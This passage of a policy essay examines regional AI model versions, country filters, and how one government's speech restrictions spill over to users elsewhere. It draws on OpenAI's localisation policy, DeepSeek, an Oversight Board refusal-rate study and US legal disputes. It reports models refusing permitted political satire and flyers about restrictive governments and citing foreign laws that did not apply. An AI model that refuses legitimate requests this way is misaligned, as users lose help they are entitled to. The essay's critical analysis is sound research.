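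A switched-off module may also still be on the server. If a court bans storage, as the Munich court did with the memorised songs, the developer has to keep the module off its computers in that country. For bans on use, *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes a design that checks a user's permissions before choosing which modules to run, so the operator can show that restricted modules were not used for an answer. Blocking access to the modules doesn't make their contents useful, and the paper reports a null result in one of its tests. *No More, No Less* (2026) proposes limiting which internal computations a model can use for each request. This hides knowledge more deeply than an instruction does, but the limit is reversible and the weights stay the same.

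Other researchers are trying to avoid building each version by hand. Ten separate policies have 1,024 possible subsets, and *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) uses a second network to generate an adapter for whichever subset the developer chooses, including subsets it has not seen before. Reusing a finished adapter in another country looks less promising. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), adapters trained on one body of financial rules improved every model's answers about those rules, but only one model did any better on Australian case law. Those adapters were used to answer legal questions rather than suppress content, so this is only indirect evidence that each country would need its own adapter.

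### Estonia's classroom version

The regional version of ChatGPT that is easiest to defend removes very little content. Estonia announced its AI Leap programme in February 2025, planning to reach 20,000 high school students that September and 38,000 more a year later, according to Euronews (2025). Schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until parliament changed the law in December 2025, so students did not get access until late January 2026, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The pilot covered all 154 upper secondary schools.

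OpenAI describes the Estonian version as incorporating local curricula and teaching approaches. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* calls it an educational version of ChatGPT with prompts customised to Estonian teaching and culture, so it seems to be close to the lightest option. According to the Estonian-Canadian newspaper Eesti Elu, the students' versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini ask guiding questions instead of giving the solution at once. The model can still solve the problem, and students can get the answer from ordinary ChatGPT at home. The programme's organisers accept this and don't try to compete with the tools students already use.

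Estonia's example shows that a country can adapt a shared model without restricting what its people can find out, but it doesn't test what happens when a government wants something removed.

### OpenAI's rules for local versions

OpenAI's localisation policy, published on 6 February 2026, includes some red lines that apply wherever its models run. OpenAI will not let the models enable severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, and it rules out using them for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". It also commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI.

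OpenAI makes further promises in the policy about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. It may adapt the wording and style of its answers to a country, but not their "substance or balance of facts". If the law requires OpenAI to omit something, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It must also identify anything it adds.

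A notice that specific works for political censorship, but telling users that the accountant's criminal record has been withheld would reveal that the record exists. OpenAI would have to use a vaguer notice in that case than it promises in its policy.

Omissions can also change the balance of facts. If a country bans criticism of its rulers, an answer about their record would include their achievements but not their failures. The user would know that something was missing, but not how much it mattered. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, says localisation must never override the more binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance" (OpenAI, 2025). Taken together, the two documents most naturally mean that OpenAI will leave out what a law forbids, but won't rewrite the rest to favour a government.

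These promises don't cover everyone who uses OpenAI's models. The Model Spec encourages but doesn't require companies that build on the API, and organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the consumer principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that in its own consumer products the company will never use system messages, its standing instructions to the model, to deliberately compromise objectivity. Outside those products, objectivity is a default that explicit instructions can override.

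### A version for the UAE

The day OpenAI published the policy, Semafor reported that the company was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. They planned to adapt the global ChatGPT to Emirati law and to fine-tune a separate version for the government's own use, which would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

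The plan for the global ChatGPT fits the policy, at least on paper. A consumer version that favoured the monarchy would not fit, because it would change the balance of facts. The government version is harder to judge. If it counts as an organisation's subscription or as software built on the API, the consumer promises don't apply, and a political slant would break OpenAI's rules only if it crossed a red line. Using the assistant to help officials draft letters in the government's voice probably wouldn't cross one, but using it to answer citizens' questions about an arrested critic might well amount to manipulation.

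A chatbot that repeats the views of a hereditary monarchy is hard to reconcile with the purpose OpenAI gave for its OpenAI for Countries partnerships, whichever contract covers it. When OpenAI (2025) launched the programme, it promised to spread "democratic AI", which it said includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and offered countries an alternative to authoritarian AI. However, the claim that the UAE wanted a chatbot to follow its political line comes from one unnamed person, and it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed.

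OpenAI's financial ties to the UAE make it harder for the company to refuse. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI was seeking another $50 billion when Semafor published its report.

The partnership has since grown, with OpenAI signing four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. They cover government services, the state oil company, investment analysis and a five-year plan to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) describes each agreement and mentions neither a localised ChatGPT nor content restrictions. The government project is much less political than the one Semafor described. It helps officials check applications against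 regulations, starting with food imports, and officials make the final decisions.

*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government project runs on computers inside the UAE. This may matter later, because a state has more leverage over a service that depends on data centres in its territory. If OpenAI fine-tunes a version for the government, as Semafor reported, whatever the global model learned about Emirati politics will probably still be in the weights, because retraining without it would cost too much.

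### Chinese models at home and abroad

The same model weights can behave differently depending on who runs them, as the Chinese model R1 shows. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. DeepSeek's own app had a filter on top of the model. Users who asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings got a refusal, and answers on some other political subjects appeared on the screen and then vanished.

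People who ran R1 on their own computers didn't have that filter, but the model still often refused such questions or repeated the Chinese government's position because of its training. They could, however, change the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

Regulators also have different powers over a hosted service and a downloaded model. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but the order did not cover an Italian university running R1 on its own servers. If a French company offers R1 to its customers, a French court can order that company to filter the answers. When someone runs the model on a laptop, there is no intermediary for a court to order to do this.

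No order can recall weights that a developer has already published. A court can make the developer take them off its own page, and can order download sites and companies within its jurisdiction to stop offering them. But copies that people have already saved work without any connection to the developer, which usually doesn't know who has them and, under a licence like R1's, has no right to demand them back. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it.

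So the last good time for a developer to remove something is before publishing the model. Roland and colleagues suggest that the developer could take out the sensitive modules and publish only the rest. Anyone with suitable text could still train the missing subject back in, though few people would have a reason to do that for a private person's conviction.

Semafor expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, because open models are becoming small enough to run on phones and dissidents could share versions that give answers critical of their rulers. That is plausible for determined users. But most people will probably use whatever chatbot comes with their phone or job, and a government that controls those chatbots will still shape most of the answers its citizens read.

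### Twenty-five versions to test

Suppose a developer offers a global model and 25 regional versions, has 400 safety tests and publishes six releases a year. These numbers are invented. Running every test on every version would take 26 × 400 × 6 = 62,400 tests a year. The developer could avoid most of these by running the full set only on the global model and 60 local tests on each regional version.

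| Arrangement | Tests per release | Tests per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global model only | 400 | 2,400 |
| Global model fully, regional versions on 60 local tests each | 1,900 | 11,400 |
| Every version fully | 10,400 | 62,400 |

The shortcut is reasonable when a regional version differs only by an instruction about spelling or the school curriculum. It is risky when the version has been fine-tuned, because even harmless further training can undo behaviour the developer trained in earlier. A version tuned to speak an Arabic dialect might also become more willing to explain how to make a weapon, and 60 tests about dialect and local law wouldn't detect that.

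If each test takes half an hour to review, even the full programme would occupy only about 20 people, which a large developer can afford. Delay is the bigger problem. When someone discovers a dangerous flaw, the developer has to fix and retest 26 models, and it will probably start with those that have the most users, so people in small countries would use the flawed version for longest. Training each model separately would cost far more than reviewing the tests. If each model cost $300 million, a figure invented for illustration, 26 models would cost $7.8 billion per generation.

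### Where a separate version makes sense

Regional versions would let each country enforce its own law without imposing it on others. Germany could enforce its ban on Holocaust denial and France its privacy orders, while Americans could still read what American law allows. But for most orders about a model's answers, filtering by the user's location achieves much the same result at far lower cost. A separate set of weights adds something only when the law requires the content to be absent from the model itself, as with the Munich ban on storing songs, and the developer can separate that content as a block. Very few removal demands meet both conditions.

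Propaganda is the more serious worry. A filter can only remove content, whereas a fine-tuned version can fluently give the government's account, leaving no gap for readers to notice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects, because generated text now reaches every part of society. If the third government had its own version, it could train it to blame the accountant alone and would no longer need to hide the fraud.

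A developer with regional versions would also find later demands harder to resist. While everyone shares one model, the developer can tell a government that it has no separate model to alter. Country filters have already weakened that excuse, but they don't give a government a model that expresses its views. Once Abu Dhabi has its own version, other governments can ask for the same, citing each earlier concession as a precedent.

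A sensible policy is to localise language and teaching freely, omit what a valid local order covers, and refuse to build a version that argues for a government. The refusal should also cover a version that only officials would use if its answers will reach the public. OpenAI's consumer policy comes close to this, but outsiders can't easily check whether it is followed, since a user in Dubai sees only the Emirati answers. OpenAI could let researchers anywhere put the same political questions to every regional version and publish the differences. It would have to exclude questions about private individuals, because comparing those answers would reveal whose records it had agreed to hide.

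## Do one country's restrictions reach users elsewhere?

Country filters and regional versions are meant to confine a restriction to the country that wants it. Spillover occurs when a restriction also affects users in other countries. Deleting an item from shared weights always causes spillover. It can also happen without a removal demand, if a model picks up a country's limits on speech during training or a developer applies one country's rule everywhere to save money.

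### Ten models and ten governments

In March 2026 the Oversight Board put seven requests about a leader or institution to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against them and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

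The Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political freedom around the world, rates all five "not free". The comparison group was Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which Freedom House rates "free" and which have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Each request named one of four targets in each place: an office such as "the King", a specific person, a governing institution or the government as a whole.

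The researchers sent each request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia. They accessed the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and turned off those services' extra safety filters. Of 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced an answer. Automated classifiers labeled each answer as a refusal or compliance, and matched human reviewers' labels on 97% of a test sample.

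On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The rate for China was 45% (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). The difference between permissive and restrictive places is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for a restrictive place, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 27.

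The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

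Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking may be out of date. But the last three rows show that a widely used model doesn't have to treat repressive governments more gently than others.

Taiwan is an exception to the pattern. It protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Taiwan's own laws can't explain the difference. The models may have learned to treat Taiwanese politics as sensitive because China claims the island. If so, they were responding to how contentious the subject seemed and not simply to local law.

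Some refusals did mention local law. When asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro said it could not criticise him or violate lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. Thai law did not apply to the request, which came from Australia. Other refusals cited rules that the models did not follow consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan, and once said its rule covered any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

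By contrast, the models refused 41% of the opinion questions for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government, but also more likely to advise against protesting against a restrictive one. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, usually citing human rights, yet it told users there were no good reasons to protest against some of the same governments. Refusal rates for requests involving violence also did not differ significantly, at 94% for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones.

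### Why did the models refuse?

The Board examined only what the models wrote, so it can't say what caused the difference. It used few prompts in one language, tested the underlying models instead of the chatbots most people use, and didn't vary the user's location. The models' own explanations are little help, because a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its refusal.

The flyer request also left the user's location unclear. It began by saying that there was a protest in Thailand, for example, and then asked for a flyer. A model reached through a cloud service normally sees only the text of the request, so it could reasonably have assumed that the user was in Thailand and might go to prison. The Board never asked for a flyer for a protest in Brisbane, though it warns that protesters there might not get help with a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia. The limerick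 request is a cleaner test because it mentioned no protest, and models generally refused limericks less often than flyers.

Caution about users' safety is therefore a plausible cause, at least for the flyers. The opinion answers also suggest this. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive places. But a model could write the flyer and add a warning about the law. Someone in Bangkok could then decide whether to take the risk, and someone in Brisbane would still get the flyer.

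Deliberate company policy is a weaker explanation for these refusals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive places, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. If Google had decided to protect foreign rulers from criticism, it would probably have done so in both models. Policy could still have an indirect effect. All six developers tell users not to break local laws, and a model trained to respect such terms might apply Thai law to people outside Thailand.

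The evidence that government pressure shapes a model's answers is strongest for DeepSeek. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* treats censorship in these models as a result of regulations that require companies to restrict sensitive content, rather than as bias inherited from training text. In the Board's test, all 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about Chinese leaders and institutions were favourable. For DeepSeek-R1, 84% of opinions were favourable for China and 2% for Turkey. Both models ran on Google's cloud service, so the filter in DeepSeek's own app did not affect the results.

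Companies outside China also respond to officials. The Future of Free Speech's *Don't Jawbone AI Companies* reports that Google disabled consumer access to its Gemma model the day after a demand from US Senator Marsha Blackburn. No comparable evidence links the Board's results for American models to a foreign government. Asare-Kyei explains that the Board chose countries with workable disclosure procedures for its freedom of information requests. None of the five restrictive countries was among them, so the requests were very unlikely to reveal such a link.

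Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, argues in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by developers could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. Inadequate checking is the most likely explanation for most of the American models, given how inconsistent they were. A developer that had never compared its model's answers about King Charles with those about the King of Thailand wouldn't know they differed.

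The Associated Press asked several of the companies for comment but got no immediate replies, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. Calvert thinks free-speech advocates everywhere should take the study seriously. But Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) is skeptical that much will follow, since the Board has no formal way to influence most of the companies and earlier warnings about bias also came from outside researchers.

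### State media in the training text

A government that controls its press can influence a model without contacting the developer. If newspapers can't criticise the leadership, a model trained on their articles will learn from a one-sided record. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in six linked studies, five of them mainly about China (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, May 2026).

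The researchers first searched CulturaX, a large open collection of web text used for training, for passages that matched Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million, or 1.64%, of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in commercial models. They gave each model the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models completed them correctly 3 to 10% of the time. This rate was at least as high as the rate for phrases from ordinary web pages, which suggests that the models had trained on the state's wording, either directly or through pages that repeated it.

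The next study tested cause and effect by training Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, further on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The change carried over into other languages, most strongly into those with similar writing systems. This is good evidence that such text can shift a model's answers, but weaker evidence of how far it has shifted commercial models, because a short burst of extra training on one kind of material may have more effect than the same documents scattered through a full training run.

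Two further studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. In a blinded evaluation, nine human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs.

The pattern also appeared in answers to real users' questions and in answers about Russia and North Korea. In one example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

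The last study covered 37 countries that each have one dominant language. Where the press was less free, models answered questions about the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English, but the difference was small where the press was freest. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this result is a correlation. They found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, although their findings give governments a reason to try.

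This kind of spillover depends on the language of the question, not the user's location. Suppose the third government in the accountant's case has kept the minister's role in the fraud out of the country's newspapers. An emigrant in Chicago who asks about the fraud in that country's language may get the government's version, even though the American newspaper's report is available in English. A country filter can't correct this, because the developer never added a restriction that the filter could switch off for users abroad.

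State media probably doesn't explain most of the Board's results, though. The Board asked its questions in English, and the models declined to help criticise the restrictive governments but didn't generally praise them. That looks more like caution that developers added in later training.

### One strict rule for everyone

A developer may also choose to extend one country's restrictions to users elsewhere for business reasons. If it receives a French order, it can build a filter for France or apply the French rule to everyone. Applying the rule to everyone requires no location checks or separate tests, and users can't evade it with a VPN.

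Applying one country's restriction worldwide can be an easy decision for a developer because it can save money even if some users abroad cancel. In an invented example, a country filter costs $300,000 a year to run and test, while a worldwide rule costs $50,000. The worldwide rule affects 200,000 users abroad, and one in a thousand of them cancels a $240 annual subscription. The developer loses $48,000 in sales but still saves $202,000. The other 199,800 users also lose information, but the developer's accounts don't include that loss.

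If a developer applies many countries' restrictions to all users, the combined rule becomes stricter than any single country's law. For example, if thirty countries each forbade ten subjects and no two lists overlapped, the developer would have to remove 300 subjects from everyone's answers.

The law professor Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the worldwide spread of EU rules through companies' own choices. The effect depends partly on whether a company can offer different versions of its product in different markets. Developers can fairly easily vary a chatbot's answers by country, but they can't vary the weights if all countries share one model, so rules about training are more likely to spread than rules about answers.

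In January 2026, X decided to stop the Grok account from undressing people in photographs for all users worldwide. This shows that a worldwide rule can be the right choice, because few people have a legitimate interest in making such images, whereas almost anyone may want to criticise a government.

The Board's method could miss this kind of spillover because the Board looked for a gap in refusal rates between restrictive and permissive places. If a developer applied the strictest rule to every government, there would be no gap. GPT-5.2 refused almost equally often for both groups, but it refused nearly a quarter of requests to criticise governments that allow criticism. That could reflect general caution about political material, and the refusal rates alone can't show where the caution came from.

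### How to measure spillover

To find out whether a particular restriction has spread, a developer can send the same requests from several countries before and after it takes effect. Suppose a Turkish court orders a chatbot to stop mocking the president, and the developer adds a filter for Turkey. The developer prepares 1,000 varied requests for satire of the Turkish president and 1,000 matching requests about Chile's president, who serves as a control. With invented results, the refusal rates might be:

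| User's location | Target | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkey | Turkish president | 10% | 70% | +60 points |
| Germany | Turkish president | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| Germany | Chilean president | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

The three-point rise for Chile's president suggests that the model became slightly more cautious about satire in general. Subtracting those three points from the 15-point rise leaves a spillover of 12 points in Germany. The margin of error is about four points with 1,000 independent requests in each group, but it would be about 14 with 100, too wide to distinguish a 12-point spillover from none. Repeating one request many times adds less information than writing new ones.

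Further comparisons can help find the cause. If refusals in Germany rise only for requests in Turkish, the filter may be using language to guess location. If refusals still rise when the developer runs the model without its filters, the model's weights have changed. The test should include requests about protests in Berlin as well as in Turkey, to help distinguish refusals meant to protect the user from refusals meant to comply with Turkish law.

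The developer should also check for omissions, for instance whether answers about Turkish politics still mention that the mayor of Istanbul is in jail.

A developer can run the same weights with and without the filter on the same day, which rules out other updates as the cause of any difference. Outside researchers can't do that and often don't know when a restriction began. They would have to send the same requests every month to have earlier answers for comparison. The Board's requests would be a reasonable starting point if researchers varied the user's location and language.

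### What the Board recommends

The Board wants developers to disclose government requests that affect a model's output at any stage from training to use, and to explain how they responded. It also asks them to publish policies for demands that conflict with human rights law, in line with UN Guiding Principle 23. When a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer, the user should get a notice that identifies the restriction and the country.

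At every stage from selecting training data to release, developers should also look for and correct restrictions that a model has learned unintentionally. They should tell the businesses and governments that build on their models about these risks. Otherwise, a bank or charity that uses a model may pass on restrictions it doesn't know about.

These recommendations are not binding, even on Meta, the only company to which the Board issues binding recommendations, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026). Engadget notes that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board when the study came out.

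Companies have only partly adopted these measures so far. OpenAI has gone furthest on written policy, with a process for removal requests and a promise to notify users. But Asare-Kyei points out that companies' reports still give only basic information about what governments ask for. Google's AI principles and Anthropic's original constitution for Claude refer to human rights, but that falls far short of testing each model for learned restrictions.

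Social networks show that more disclosure is practical. Meta, Google and X all publish some information about government requests to remove content, and in 2024 Meta began telling users when it removed their posts because of such a request.

AI developers will find it harder to provide notices, because they often don't know why a model refused. Gemini 3 Pro's reference to lèse-majesté read like a legal notice, but Google may never have told the model to follow Thai law. A reliable notice has to come from the software that applies a restriction, since the model's own explanation may be wrong. If no restriction accounts for a refusal, the developer should treat it as a fault and retrain the model.

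## What can a developer do when two laws truly contradict each other?

In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, including some that Europeans may have had a right to erase under the GDPR. A country filter can't resolve this kind of conflict, because it hides data without deleting it.

The order arose from copyright lawsuits by The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom. The publishers wanted to search users' conversations for copies of their articles. The order covered only stored conversations and didn't require OpenAI to keep, change or delete any model's weights.

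### The deleted ChatGPT conversations

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. But she asked whether it could set aside the conversations users wanted deleted, and whether any law prevented this or OpenAI was merely unwilling. OpenAI's lawyers mentioned "numerous privacy laws and regulations" around the world. After the publishers raised the matter again, Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May to preserve all such conversations from then on, even where those laws might require deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). She repeated the lawyers' phrase but didn't discuss any particular foreign law or weigh it against the publishers' need for evidence.

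OpenAI gave Wang little to weigh. In a letter the next day, it asked her to reconsider because the order overrode its "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to users. Kennedys' *OpenAI and the cross-border data dilemma* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reports that this motion cited the GDPR, but the letter doesn't mention it. Wang refused on 16 May. She noted that OpenAI had not answered her January question until it told her it was now taking steps to comply. She also worried that someone might use ChatGPT to get around the Times' paywall, hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence.

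At a hearing on 27 May she said the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In June OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, enough for the publishers to sample, and that nothing suggested the deleted ones contained more copied articles. It also argued that the burden on users was disproportionate because, it said, the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. Finally, it argued that the publishers had won the order by falsely accusing it of destroying data because of the lawsuit. All three arguments relied on American procedure rather than the GDPR or comity. Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve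 User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had infringed copyright.

The duty ended through negotiation. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) records an agreement that OpenAI could stop saving deleted conversations as of 26 September. OpenAI would keep those it had already saved, except for requests sent from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the UK. It must still keep conversations from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named, wherever the users are.

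The order suspended deletion for European users for up to 136 days, whereas OpenAI normally purges deleted conversations within 30 days. Asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) only that it had to follow the law and that the demand didn't match its privacy standards. Whether the order was a violation depends on whether the GDPR's exception for legal claims covers lawsuits outside Europe. Kennedys considers that unresolved, but if the exception does cover them, the two laws may never have contradicted each other.

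### Foreign censorship as a consumer protection problem

The US government has also complained that American companies obey foreign law too readily. On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies. The FTC named Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X among the recipients, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

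Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In the letter to the companies, the FTC chairman argued that Americans don't expect a company to censor them to appease a foreign power, so such censorship may deceive them, especially if the company doesn't prominently disclose the reason. He added that applying a country's legal demands to consumers outside that country might be unfair. He was particularly concerned about companies that apply one policy everywhere to simplify compliance, even when the foreign law doesn't require it.

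The letter is only a warning, and the past FTC cases Ferguson cited were about broken promises on encryption and security, not foreign censorship. By statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Hiding the accountant's old conviction from readers in Chicago would hardly meet that test, but hiding a minister's part in a fraud might, though the FTC would have to explain how losing political information injures consumers.

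In July 2026 the FTC, acting on an executive order from President Trump, proposed a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs. The FTC reasons that these companies have led users to expect the most accurate output their systems can produce, so a company that deliberately steers a model towards a hidden objective deceives them. The statement mainly targets state law, particularly Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The FTC argues that obeying a state law doesn't excuse deception, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires it.

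The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, complained in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the FTC's proposal overlooks foreign influence, though its main concern was state media in training data and search results, not removal demands. The FTC's reasoning about deception would still cover many foreign orders. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) notes that the company's motive makes no legal difference. The FTC's examples include changing outputs under political pressure, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Both examples would apply to a chatbot that followed a foreign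 court's order by omitting the minister's scandal from its answers to Americans without telling them.

Federal law can override a Colorado statute, but a Turkish order stays binding in Turkey whatever the FTC's position. According to ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the proposal exempts limits on speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. A filter against child abuse images would therefore be exempt, but withholding the accountant's conviction probably wouldn't be, because the information is true and comes from a public trial.

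Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could avoid the charge of deception by clearly telling users that it is putting other objectives ahead of what they asked for or would expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a line buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and doubts whether a general statement that outputs comply with the law would be. A notice beside each affected answer would probably be enough. Since such a notice could expose the accountant, it is better in that case to restrict the answers only in Europe, which leaves nothing to disclose to American users. A developer that deleted the conviction from the shared weights couldn't limit the restriction to Europe. Disclosure also wouldn't answer Ferguson's argument that exporting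 foreign censorship is unfair, which the proposal doesn't address.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about what their models say, and that the FTC's proposal would make a government agency the judge of accuracy. ZwillGen objects that there is no neutral model to compare a "steered" one with, because developers shape every model's answers. This objection is much weaker against a country filter, because the developer can run the same model with and without the filter to see how the filter steers its answers.

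At the end of August 2026, the federal government's official record still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final statement wouldn't have the force of law, though it would show which companies the FTC might pursue.

In Equustek, Google failed to get the Canadian order lifted because no American law required it to show the websites. If the FTC obtained an order forbidding a developer to withhold an answer from Americans, the developer could show a foreign court the direct conflict that Google lacked.

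### Arguing before the court that gave the order

Asking for a narrower order is usually the least burdensome option, but the developer must be able to separate the data or users it wants to exclude. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) recommends building systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product, and offering courts limits by time, place or group of users. The October agreement in the OpenAI case is a precedent for this approach. It separated European conversations from the rest, and OpenAI might have spared its European users months of data retention by proposing this in January.

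A developer can also plead comity. The leading American case on foreign evidence is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987), in which people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sought documents from the French manufacturers. A French statute forbade the companies to hand them over. The US Supreme Court held that such a statute doesn't take away an American court's power to order production, but that judges should consider foreign interests case by case. It listed five factors. Applied by analogy to preservation, they favour OpenAI more than they would favour the developer if the newspaper sued it over the trial report:

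| Factor | Deleted ChatGPT conversations | Trial report in the training files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance to the lawsuit | Low for nearly all of them | High, since it is the article at issue |
| How specific the request is | Covers almost everything | Covers one article and its copies |
| Whether the information originated in the US | Much of it came from users abroad | It came from an American newspaper |
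| Other ways to get the evidence | Sampling billions of retained conversations | Few, since the newspaper's own copy doesn't prove what the developer copied |
| Competing national interests | Privacy of millions of people against copyright enforcement | Privacy of one person against copyright enforcement |

Nobody can know whether Wang would have decided differently if OpenAI had gone through these factors. American courts often order production anyway. In *Finjan v. Zscaler* (2019), a federal court in California considered the same factors and ordered a company to produce a UK-based employee's emails despite the GDPR.

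Articles 48 and 49 of the GDPR can support a comity argument. Under Article 48, a foreign judgment that requires a company to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, unless the GDPR permits the transfer on other grounds. Kennedys says the order to OpenAI arguably put the company in breach of Article 48. That seems to stretch the article, because Wang had ordered OpenAI to keep data, not to transfer or disclose it. The article matters more when a court orders a company to hand data over. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI later lost its attempt to limit what it would produce from a sample of 20 million conversations.

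Article 49 of the GDPR allows data transfers that are necessary for legal claims, so it can help a company obey an American order if the company sends only what the case requires. The European Data Protection Board's 2018 guidelines accept that such transfers can include evidence gathering before a civil trial abroad. The GDPR's exception to erasure uses nearly the same words, so there is a good argument that a company may also keep data for an American lawsuit. A developer that relies on this argument should keep only what the lawsuit requires and delete it when the case ends.

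### Help from a court at home

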